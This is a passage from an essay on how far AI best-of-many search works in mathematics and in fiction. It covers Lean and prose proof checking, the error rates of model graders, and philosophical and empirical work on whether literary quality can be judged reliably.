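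Another comparison suggests that revision can add a lot. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 89.0% of 672 Putnam problems in one attempt each. A simpler set-up with the same model, run by another team, solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset in 32 attempts each. This difference doesn't cleanly measure revision against resampling, because the simpler set-up could also use tools and one h1 attempt may involve far more computing than one of its attempts. Removing only the summaries between h1's rounds reduced the number of problems it solved from 598 to 554 out of 672.

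Managing the search more elaborately made less difference than DeepMind expected. After the full version of AlphaProof Nexus had solved its nine Erdős statements, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave them to the basic version, which has no judges, shared sketches or help from AlphaProof, and it solved all nine. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the hardest statements, but about twice as much on most of the others. Since the test used only problems that the full version had solved, it can't show whether the basic version would have solved any that the full one missed.

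The strength of the model made the biggest difference. Two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine statements in 100 attempts at each, even with Lean's feedback, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none. So even with a reliable checker, some models are too weak to find a proof in a realistic number of attempts. When a model has a small chance of success, the checker lets people try repeatedly and trust a proof that passes, and revision makes that chance larger.

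Writing proofs in Lean also takes extra work. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, especially if it must first prove standard results that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. AlphaProof Nexus had most of its successes in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable pieces. In other areas, a model may get further by writing its proof in ordinary language, but then someone has to check it without Lean.

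## Proofs in ordinary language

A model that writes proofs in English and formulas, as most mathematicians do, can attempt the same theorem as many times as one that writes in Lean, and each proof is still right or wrong. But Lean's kernel cannot check a prose proof, so a person or another model has to decide whether every step follows. Comparing search in prose and in Lean therefore helps to test two explanations of why search works in mathematics. Search should work about as well in prose if the reason is the nature of mathematics, and much worse if the reason is the automatic checker.

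### How a prose proof gets its grade

A referee reads a proof step by step and fills in what the author left out. Referees wrongly accept proofs when a real gap looks like a routine omission. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives an example from Rethlas, a system that Liu helped to develop. In Rethlas, one model writes a proof and another, starting fresh, referees it. A proof about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a book. Because the book was copyrighted and Rethlas must quote in full every result it cites, it cited a survey of the book instead. The survey's version of the theorem lacked the part that the proof needed, but the referee model let this through.

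False rejections happen when a step is sound but the referee can't see why. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a case from November 2025 in which the referee was human. Wouter van Doorn posted an argument about square-free numbers on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, and Terence Tao replied that he had found a flaw. After a quick exchange of comments, Tao agreed that the argument worked.

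Models grade prose proofs well when they have something to compare them with. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a strong model with a reference solution and a marking scheme can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, and for a simple pass or fail the model doesn't need to be strong. The reference solution plays the same role as the answer key in Wei's essay, but an open problem doesn't have one.

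Model graders are less reliable on research mathematics. *LemmaBench* (2026) gave models one attempt to prove each research-level lemma and had other models judge the proofs. Human experts then rejected 17% to 33% of the proofs that the model judges had accepted.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) attributes the need for human graders partly to the "often subjective nature" of prose proofs. Referees do differ on how much detail a proof may leave out, but whether a step is valid is much less subjective.

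### Seven hundred conjectures marked open

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest record of a search in which the checker reads proofs in prose and can make mistakes. Google DeepMind gave a system built on its Gemini model 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. A model screened the answers, and human experts graded those that passed.

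| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Conjectures tried | 700 |
| Answers that passed the model's screening | 212 |
| Answers that experts could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers that settled the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 |

The screening saved the experts from checking 488 answers, but 137 of the 200 they could grade were wrong. The experts recognised no correct answer for at most 637 problems, and the system passed a wrong answer on more than a fifth of these. Lean would have rejected those wrong answers. Another 50 answers were valid but addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and Lean would have accepted them.

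Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate, because eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature and nobody knows how many of the other 687 conjectures also have forgotten solutions there. The experts also did not grade the rejected answers, so the count leaves out any correct ones among them.

Feng and colleagues reduced the number of new solutions to five when one turned out to be a rediscovery, and Quanta Magazine later gave the totals as four new and nine old. Feng's team concluded that most of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without giving the source.

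Other people have also mistaken a known result for a new one, an error that no proof checker, formal or otherwise, tests for. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user of the website pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper.

The experts found about one new solution for every 42 answers they received. That is a lot of reading for results of modest importance, but it is still far less than reading 700 answers, and by the end mathematicians knew which proofs were good.

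### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would always be less than *n* to the power 1 + δ once *n* is large enough. Most experts believed him. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its unreleased models had found arrangements with at least that many pairs for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

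Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger and larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at distance one. Existing theorems of algebraic number theory guaranteed that suitable systems exist.

The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no program guiding it through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the argument, simplified it and published their own version.

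The checking was quick by the standards of famous problems. OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory, and he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, gave the proof's length as a reason. It fits on a few pages, and people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one.

OpenAI disclosed less about the search than about the proof. After checking the proof, it ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing and published a graph of how often they succeeded. That is the right kind of measurement, but OpenAI picked this problem because a model had already solved it. The announcement leaves out how many problems were in the collection, how many wrong proofs the model wrote for them, and how staff singled this one out. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing with Alon and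 colleagues, made the same complaint as Tao about unreported failures. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find one.

Tim Gowers, also in that paper, proposed a way to think about which proofs a search can reach. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and suppose that it takes *k* bits to write down. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, so the difficulty is roughly

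2ᵏ + *t*

where *t* is the time the expert needs once the hints are right. A proof that needs ten bits of hints is within reach of about a thousand tries, and one that needs thirty bits takes about a billion. Gowers guessed that the hints for the unit-distance problem are fairly short. One is simply to look for a counterexample, which hardly anyone had done seriously. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he was not saying it had happened this way.

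Arul Shankar, who read the model's working, found that it went quickly through many ideas, most of them attempts at a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the right one. Much of the search therefore took place inside a single sample. The formula also leaves out the work of identifying which of the 2ᵏ tries succeeded. This takes almost no work in Lean, but when the proofs are in prose, somebody has to read them or trust a model to do so.

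Litt said that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best independent work by AI had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. Three months earlier, he had published an essay called *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, after Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible book of a certain length. Such a library would contain every short proof, along with a vast number of copies of each that have a single wrong line.

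### Models that check their own work

Price gets proofs from a chatbot by asking for a solution, giving it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeating this until he has something that looks workable. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who will. The method contributed to a paper on Erdős problem 1196 that Price and Barreto wrote with Tao and others.

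Rethlas automates the same loop. The copy that writes the proof keeps its notes and its record of failed ideas between rounds. The copy that referees starts afresh each round and is given only the proof and its references. Liu explains that the roles are separate because a model, like a human author, tends to accept its own proof, and asking it to check itself removes errors "only mildly". The loop ends when the referee finds no errors or gaps.

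Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, took 44 minutes to produce the proof about algebraic groups, which was correct except for the faulty citation. The more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof in OpenAI's ordinary chat window. Liu chose this and similar comparisons as case studies, and the two sides used different amounts of computing, so the comparisons show what the loop can do but not how often it succeeds.

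A harder test used a result that no model could have seen. Ronnie Cheng had just finished a paper on matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in algebra, and delayed posting it so that Liu's group could try to prove its main results. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas wrote three drafts, and its referee rejected all three. Danus, a larger system, then succeeded in about five days. Its leading model gives small problems to several workers, and a fresh referee judges every claim they submit. Accepted claims go into a shared store, where any worker can build on them.

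Danus accepted 3,157 claims in that run and used 499 of them for the main theorem. When a proof depends on so many claims, the referee has to be very accurate. If each accepted claim has a one in a thousand chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 are true is about 61%. If the chance is one in a hundred, that falls below 1%. A search that uses Lean can build on any number of lemmas without this risk. Danus limits the damage by recording which claims depend on which, so withdrawing a false claim also removes everything built on it. Liu still lists occasional false acceptances among the system's weaknesses.

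### Papers that nobody has read

All of this assumes that a competent person eventually reads the proof. Bloom, who sees many of the proofs people post about Erdős problems, says this has become a serious difficulty. People without much mathematical training ask a model to write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper, and the text grows with every round until it is 100 or 200 pages long. He told Quanta Magazine that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

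A hundred-page paper may well be correct, but a reader with no particular reason to trust it probably won't check it. Wang's remark about the unit-distance proof suggests that even experts have limited patience when the result is famous.

Companies produce unread mathematics too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. According to Liu, about half of the papers were unverified at the time. OpenAI withdrew three for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised fourteen more within days. These counts cover only errors noticed in the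 first week, so they are weak evidence of how many remain.

People can be organised to read the proofs, but they must be experts in each field. First Proof is a test in which mathematicians set problems from their own current research. In the first round, OpenAI's model solved about five of the ten problems, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For the second round, Abouzaid and Srivastava published the referees' reports along with the proofs in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Refereeing a thousand samples per problem in this way would not be feasible.

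### Finding an error and confirming it

A model grader could relieve these referees if it missed few errors and raised few false alarms. OSVerify, another system from Liu's circle, divides the task between two models. The first goes through the proof piece by piece and lists every possible error. The second judges, one at a time, whether each is imaginary, minor or serious. The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. Models that fail to spot a mistake can often correct it once someone tells them where it is.

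Its developers tested it on three collections of proofs that people had already graded. The newest, FirstProof-Eval, contains 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to the problems from both rounds of First Proof. The table shows each method's false acceptance rate when the method may reject at most 5% of the correct proofs.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by a judge model | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
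| Vote among 16 readings | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

A figure of 100% means that the judge could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. The developers deliberately used a weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a grader facing mathematics beyond its ability. The strongest models would presumably do better. The figures are also rough, because the newest collection has only 35 correct proofs and the 5% limit therefore allows a single false rejection.

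These error rates are currently far too high for a wide search. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a grader passes 38% of wrong proofs, about one in five accepted proofs would be correct. For problems that take thousands of samples to solve, almost all the accepted proofs would be wrong.

Much of the accuracy comes from the step that confirms suspected errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes another method of finding suspected errors. It also tests graders on papers that were later corrected by their authors, checking whether they identify the right theorem or passage. When Liu's colleagues required this method never to reject a correct proof in Hard2Verify, it could not reject any wrong ones by itself. It caught 92.6% of them when OSVerify's second model sorted real errors from false alarms.

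With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. It found a substantive mistake in each of eleven papers on central problems that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived the corrections. Twelve rounds of checking by models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem more than 55 years old. OSVerify then found an error and suggested repairs. People close to the system picked these successes, which don't show how many errors it missed. The twelve clean reports also show that a proof may still be wrong when model graders find nothing.

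In each of these cases the grader identified a step in the proof and explained why it fails, rather than only giving a score, so an expert could settle the matter without rereading the whole proof. Tao's objection to van Doorn also concerned a single step, which the two of them could argue about until they agreed. This is why a checker that is often wrong can still make search worthwhile in prose mathematics. Experts lose some time to its false alarms, but the real errors it finds lead to a repair or a withdrawal that hardly anyone disputes.

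Researchers can also have a model search for proofs in ordinary language and leave the final check to Lean. OpenAI's model found the arguments for the ten results the company announced in August 2026. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computing needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. When Lean makes the final check, as in AlphaProof Nexus, a grader's mistakes waste effort but don't let a flawed proof through.

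## What checking literary quality would require

When a referee objects to a step in a proof, the author can repair the step, show that it was sound, or withdraw the proof. An editor can also point to the scene where a story goes flat. But the author may reread the scene and still like it, and nobody can demonstrate that this is a mistake. Disputes like this make Premise 4, that literary quality has no check as cheap and reliable as Lean, seem obvious. People who assert it may mean any of three things:

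- No story is really better than another, and readers simply like different things.
- Some stories are better than others, but no rule decides which.
- Readers have a usable standard, but applying it takes hours and gives different results with different readers.

The argument about search depends only on the claim that judging fiction is slow and noisy. If no story were better than another, the argument would fail, because a search can't miss the best draft if there is no best draft. Even if no rule defines literary quality, checking could still be very good, since people recognise faces without following a rule that anyone could write down.

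The two stronger claims would limit how far better programs could help, and philosophers have argued about them since the eighteenth century.

### Hume's judges and the key in the cask

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* first sets out the sceptic's case that every feeling about a poem is "right", because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself. A thousand people can therefore respond differently to the same poem without any of them being mistaken, whereas at most one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true.

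Hume replies that people accept the equality of tastes only when the works are close in merit. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it is little help in a search, because the best drafts from one model are likely to be close in merit.

Hume's main example comes from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume argues that the two men had the finer palates even before anyone found the key, although they couldn't yet have proved it. He thought that general rules drawn from admired works can provide similar proof in criticism.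 But the key proves only that there was iron and leather in the wine, not that they made it worse.

Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense and delicate perception who have practised on the art in question, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice. He admits that they are rare. They also have to read a work more than once, because a first reading comes with "a flutter or hurry of thought", and some showy writing pleases at first and then palls. Checking a thousand drafts this way would require a panel of exceptional readers, each reading every draft at least twice. Hume's other test, lasting admiration, takes too long to use in a search. His example is Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day.

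The usual objection is that the standard is circular if a true judge can be recognised only by a preference for good books. Hume answered that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, open to investigation like any other. Some of the qualities are easy to test. An editor could plant a small contradiction in a story and see which readers notice, or give readers the same pair of drafts a month apart and see whether their choice changes. Such tests would screen out careless readers but would not show that the careful ones prefer the better drafts.

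Hume also accepted that good judges may differ without either being at fault, because of temperament or the customs of their time and country. In his example, a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A search can handle these differences if whoever requests the story says which readers it is for.

### Kant on proofs and votes

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Critique of Judgement* that a judgement of taste claims more than a private liking. Someone who calls a flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, but doesn't expect this of its smell, which delights one person and gives another a headache. Yet Kant thought nothing could force anyone to agree that the flower is beautiful.

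Neither a vote nor a set of rules can verify literary quality. If a hundred people praise a poem that leaves a reader cold, he may wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but their praise doesn't make him find it beautiful. Kant says that if a poem satisfied every rule of the famous critics and still displeased him, he would sooner believe that the rules were wrong or didn't apply. Similarly, someone who likes every ingredient in a dish still judges the dish by tasting it.

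If Kant is right, there can be no strict equivalent of the proof checker Lean for stories, because nothing a writer could attach to a story would oblige someone who hadn't read it to find it good.

But a search only has to predict which draft an editor will like. It doesn't have to prove to her that the draft is beautiful, because she can read it and judge for herself, as Kant requires. Votes and rules may be good predictors even if they are useless as proofs. Kant allowed that other people's unfavourable judgement can rightly make us doubt our own. He also described a young poet who defends his poem against everyone, then changes his own mind once practice has sharpened his judgement. He thought that taste, more than any other ability, needs examples of what people have admired longest, so a program trained on admired stories would at least have the right material.

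### Sibley's man without taste

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Frank Sibley (1959) distinguished two kinds of remark about art. Anyone of normal intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters and is about life in a manufacturing town, but it takes taste to notice that the characters never come to life or that an episode strikes a false note. Sibley accepted that the qualities that take taste to notice depend on plain features such as the words on the page, but he denied that any list of plain features is enough to establish them.

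Plain features can never prove that an aesthetic word such as "delicate" applies. A vase can be pale, thin and gently curved and still be insipid rather than delicate. The same feature can even have opposite effects, as when regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous. Plain features can only rule an aesthetic word out. A painting entirely in pale pastels, for instance, can't be garish. Most ordinary words without a strict definition work differently, because enough facts can establish that they apply. If someone regularly leaves work unfinished and avoids every effort, at some point one can't deny that this person is lazy.

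Sibley imagined a man who has no taste and hides this by following rules he has worked out from careful observation. He would often say the right thing, but a slight change in the object could make his rules fail without warning. A judge model that relies on such rules is vulnerable to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

Tomáš Kulka, in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, discusses a reply by the philosopher Eddy Zemach. People often hear a friend describe a film in plain terms and conclude that it is probably good. Like any conclusion from experience, this is sometimes wrong, but the description helps. Zemach compares the man without taste to a colour-blind physicist, who can't see red but can sort red objects from green ones just by measuring the wavelength of the light they reflect. Nobody has found a corresponding measurement for stories, and it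 might be extremely complicated, but Sibley's argument doesn't show that a program couldn't learn to approximate it.

Kulka accepts Sibley's thesis for positive judgements but thinks that negative ones do follow rules. If so, a program could discard bad drafts but couldn't choose among the rest. Playing devil's advocate, he also argues that works of art can't even be ranked, because their qualities have no common measure. A search has to rank drafts, but if two truly can't be compared, choosing either one is no mistake. Incomparability would harm the search only if it were so widespread that no draft was clearly worse than another, and Hume's molehill example is a good argument against that.

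A search also needs verdicts, which are judgements only of how good a work is. Sibley set these aside in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, reprinted in 2001, which separates them from judgements such as "delicate" or "moving". A program that detected every delicate passage would still have to decide whether those passages made the story better.

### What a program can check in a story

Some literary requirements are as exact as mathematical ones. A lipogram is a text that avoids a chosen letter, and Georges Perec wrote a novel, *La Disparition*, without the letter *e*. A computer can check a lipogram almost instantly and without error. Writing one doesn't require a search, because a program can set the probability of every token containing an *e* to zero as the model writes. Every draft then passes the check, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

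A sonnet's metre is harder to check. In the usual English form, a sonnet has fourteen rhymed lines of ten syllables, with the stress on every second syllable. A program with a pronouncing dictionary can check most of this, but a strict program would reject some of Shakespeare's sonnets. Sonnet 126 has twelve lines, Sonnet 145 has eight syllables per line, and Sonnet 20 has eleven. Loosening the rules would admit these poems along with many clumsy ones. A perfect score for regularity may also be a sign of monotony, as Sibley's example of the two poems suggests.

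A detective story is supposed to be fair, meaning that the reader sees the clues before the detective explains them. A program or a model could list the facts used in the solution and check that each appears earlier. An attentive reader must also be able to work out the answer, though in a good puzzle most readers don't. To test this, one could ask a hundred readers to name the murderer before they read the last chapter. If ninety are right, the puzzle is too easy, and if nobody is, it may be unfair. But each draft would need a hundred new readers. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the narrator turns out to be the murderer and has left out the crucial minutes without telling a direct lie. Readers have argued ever since about whether this twist, which made the book famous, is fair.

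Machines are well suited to checking continuity in a long novel. If a novel states 500 facts about ages, dates and places, 124,750 pairs of them might conflict, far more than an editor can keep in mind. But some conflicts hardly matter. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the second, and both books are still popular. Hume said the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers despite his incoherent stories, through the force and variety of his writing. Other conflicts are deliberate, because the narrator is lying or confused, and a strict checker would reject the book for contradictions that are central to it.

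If half of 1,000 novels contain a contradiction that the author would want to fix, a program that runs these checks can save the editor from reading 500 of them. But if such mistakes are unrelated to a novel's other merits, the remaining 500 are no better written on average than the original 1,000. The editor still has to read them to find the best one.

### How far readers agree

Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, measured how much ordinary readers agree about stories. They used 1,056 stories based on 96 prompts from an online writing forum. Each prompt had one story by a person and one by each of ten programs. Three paid workers from an online marketplace scored each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

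The measure of agreement is an intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between stories, as opposed to differences between readers or chance. Chhun and colleagues calculated it for the average of three readers. If one reader has reliability *r*, the average of *n* readers has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so one can work back to a single reader, and forward to the number of readers needed for a reliability of 0.9. The last two columns of the table come from this formula.

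| Criterion | Average of three readers | One reader | Readers needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.30 | 22 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.24 | 30 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.22 | 32 |
| Empathy with the characters | 0.34 | 0.15 | 53 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.12 | 67 |
| Surprise at the ending | 0.28 | 0.11 | 70 |

Readers agreed less about coherence than about almost any other criterion, even though it seems the most objective of these after relevance. One human-written story, about an exterminator who must fight every animal he has killed, received coherence scores of 5, 2 and 4 and complexity scores of 1, 3 and 4. The estimates of agreement are rough, especially for coherence, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.48. Chhun and colleagues describe the agreement as fair to moderate and in line with other studies of machine-written text.

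Better readers might agree more. The workers earned 28 cents for a task meant to take 90 to 120 seconds, a much quicker reading than Hume recommended, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists the lack of literary experts among the study's limitations. But the stories also differed widely in quality. Human stories averaged 3.76 across the six criteria, while those by the best program, a version of the early model GPT-2, averaged 2.73. Readers would probably agree less about a thousand drafts from one good model.

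The gap between people and programs was still clear, because each average combined 288 readings, three for each of 96 stories. Readers who disagree about single stories can still show reliably which of two writers is better, which is useful for comparing models. But a search has to choose a single story, and disagreement between readers affects that choice the most.

Some of the criteria were also only weakly related. Coherent stories tended to be engaging, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but the correlation between relevance and surprise was only 0.16. Combining the six scores into one number for a search therefore requires choosing how much each should count, and different weights may select different stories.

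More readers help only if their disagreement is noise. Suppose half the readers give draft A a 5 and the other half give it a 1, while everyone gives draft B a 3.2. Draft B has the higher average, though half the readers much prefer A. Using a thousand readers instead of ten would only make the search choose B more reliably. *The Reader is the Metric* links conflicting evaluations of AI fiction to differences between kinds of readers as well as features of the texts, which suggests that some of the disagreement isn't noise.

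### When readers know what others chose

Averaging also assumes that readers judge independently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested what happens when they don't. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split at random into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

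In every world, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among independent listeners. The same song also did very differently from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs, as measured by the independent listeners' choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

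A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

A novel takes much longer to try than a song, and books are also reviewed and advertised, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that sales measure quality. They also complicate Hume's test of time. Hume thought good taste spreads because each person who comes to admire a real poet leads someone else to do the same. Salganik and colleagues found that the same process can spread admiration that began by chance. Homer's reputation is impressive because it survived in such different societies, but later readers knew that earlier ones had admired him, so their judgments were not independent like those of the eight separate worlds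 in the experiments.

Anyone using readers to choose a draft can easily keep them from influencing each other's scores by hiding the scores until everyone has finished. If ten readers discuss the drafts first, their scores may provide little more information than the score of the most persuasive reader.

### The cost of reading

A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading a thousand drafts would take 6,000 hours, which is three years of full-time work, or six if the judge reads everything twice, as Hume recommended. At $20 an hour, reading each draft once would cost $120,000, about twelve times what Adamczewski and Bloom estimated for one solved Erdős conjecture. Reliable scores on engagement require 32 readers per draft, which would take 192,000 hours.

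As with the noisy judge earlier, a fixed budget of reading is better spent on fewer drafts, and the scores for engagement allow an estimate for real readers. Take the reliability of 0.22 for one reader's score on engagement, and treat the average opinion of all such readers as the true quality. The correlation between one reader's score and true quality is then the square root of 0.22, or 0.47. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, 1,000 readings produce these gains over a random draft:

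| Drafts | Readers for each | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.5 |

A hundred drafts with ten readers each is close to the best way to divide 1,000 readings. Generating the other 900 drafts would be easy, but having them read too would leave too few readers for each draft. This is the clearest practical difference from a search with Lean, where every extra attempt helps because one check is enough to establish whether a proof is valid.

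Screening the novels by their openings would save most of the time. Reading the first 2,500 words of 1,000 novels takes 167 hours, and reading the 50 most promising in full takes another 300, so the total falls from 6,000 hours to 467. But this method would miss novels that start slowly and end well, and favour those whose first ten pages are the best part.

### Merit and what others have written

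A correct proof stays correct even if others have already proved the theorem. When Barreto and Price learned that Erdős had already settled problem 333, their result lost its novelty, but this didn't affect whether their argument was valid. In fiction, quality is harder to separate from novelty. If a model produced *Don Quixote* word for word, the text would be as good as it ever was, but no editor would accept it as a new novel. Readers may also tire of a shadow that stands for grief after a hundred stories have used it, even if it was striking in the first.

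The checker therefore needs information about what the intended readers have already read, as well as the draft. Hume similarly said that only someone used to better poetry finds a vulgar ballad harsh or dull. A program can detect copying by comparing a draft with published books, but whether a familiar device has become tiresome depends on the audience, and some readers of romances and detective stories want the familiar pattern.

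An editor who reads many drafts from one model will see the same names, images and endings repeatedly, so draft 900 may seem worse than it would have if she had read it first. Giving each reader the drafts in a different random order would spread this effect evenly across the drafts. Random ordering would not help if a thousand writers ran the same search with the same model and judge. Each might get a story that seems fresh on its own, but their readers would find the thousand stories similar.

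### Would appreciating a symphony be enough to compose one?

Computer scientists have a more optimistic idea of what a good judge of art could achieve, which comes from the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check within such a time. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution can be far harder than checking it.

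Lance Fortnow reports in *P=NP and the Arts* (2005) that the theorist Steven Rudich, when asked why he thought P and NP differ, answered that he could recognise great music but couldn't create it. Scott Aaronson turned this into one of ten arguments that they differ in *Reasons to believe* (2006). If P equalled NP, he wrote, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow a proof step by step would be Gauss.

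Suppose a fast program outputs "yes" for every musical score that a certain listener would love and "no" for all others. Finding a score of a given length that gets a "yes" is then a problem in NP. If P equalled NP, a computer could find one without trying the enormous number of possible scores or sampling from a model.

The argument requires a program that can recognise great music. Rudich can recognise it, but nobody can copy his ability into a computer. A reply under Aaronson's post, evidently his own, limited the claim to creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, and admitted that Mozart is "a tougher sell" than Gauss. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), Aaronson replaced the whole post with a more technical argument that doesn't use the symphony example, and regretted having aimed for literary eloquence.

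Avi Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, took the idea more seriously, though he said he was pushing his luck. He suggested that our satisfaction on reading a novel may come from completing an evaluation that is highly individual but efficient. "Efficient" here means that the time required doesn't explode as the text gets longer. Reading meets this standard, since a novel twice as long takes only about twice as long to read. But if one novel takes six hours, reading a thousand drafts would take an impractical 6,000 hours.

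The symphony remark also holds only if a listener can judge every possible score. Her taste developed on music that people wrote, but a perfect search would return any score she approved, including strange ones she approved only because of a flaw in her judgement. Similarly, a search through proofs can return one that works only because of a mistake in the theorem's statement. The remark also requires her taste to stay fixed, though after ten symphonies of the kind she loves she may want something else.

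Fortnow doubted that fast search would produce art even if P equalled NP. He argued that a program fitted to Shakespeare's plays would only extrapolate from them and couldn't add the new ideas Shakespeare would have brought to his next one. A commenter who signed as Boaz proposed fitting a program to the audience instead, by trying to learn the circuit that Rudich uses to appreciate art and then searching for works that satisfy it. Training a judge model is an attempt to learn such a circuit, and best-of-many search is a crude way to look for works that satisfy it.

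## How well programs judge stories

A program that predicted readers' choices well could do most of the reading in a search for a good story. Several research teams have built models that judge stories and measured how often the models agree with people.

### How to build a judge model

Developers start with pairs of stories for which they know which one people preferred. In the Bradley–Terry method, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons, they add a final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number for each story. Training then reduces the average of

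loss = log(1 + exp(−*d*))

over all the pairs, where *d* is the preferred story's score minus the other's. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred story is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. The judge scores each story separately, so ranking a thousand drafts takes a thousand readings.

A generative judge reads two stories together and outputs "A" or "B", sometimes after writing a comparison. Finding one winner among a thousand drafts therefore takes at least 999 comparisons. Developers can train a generative judge on the same kind of pairs or use a general model with a grading prompt.

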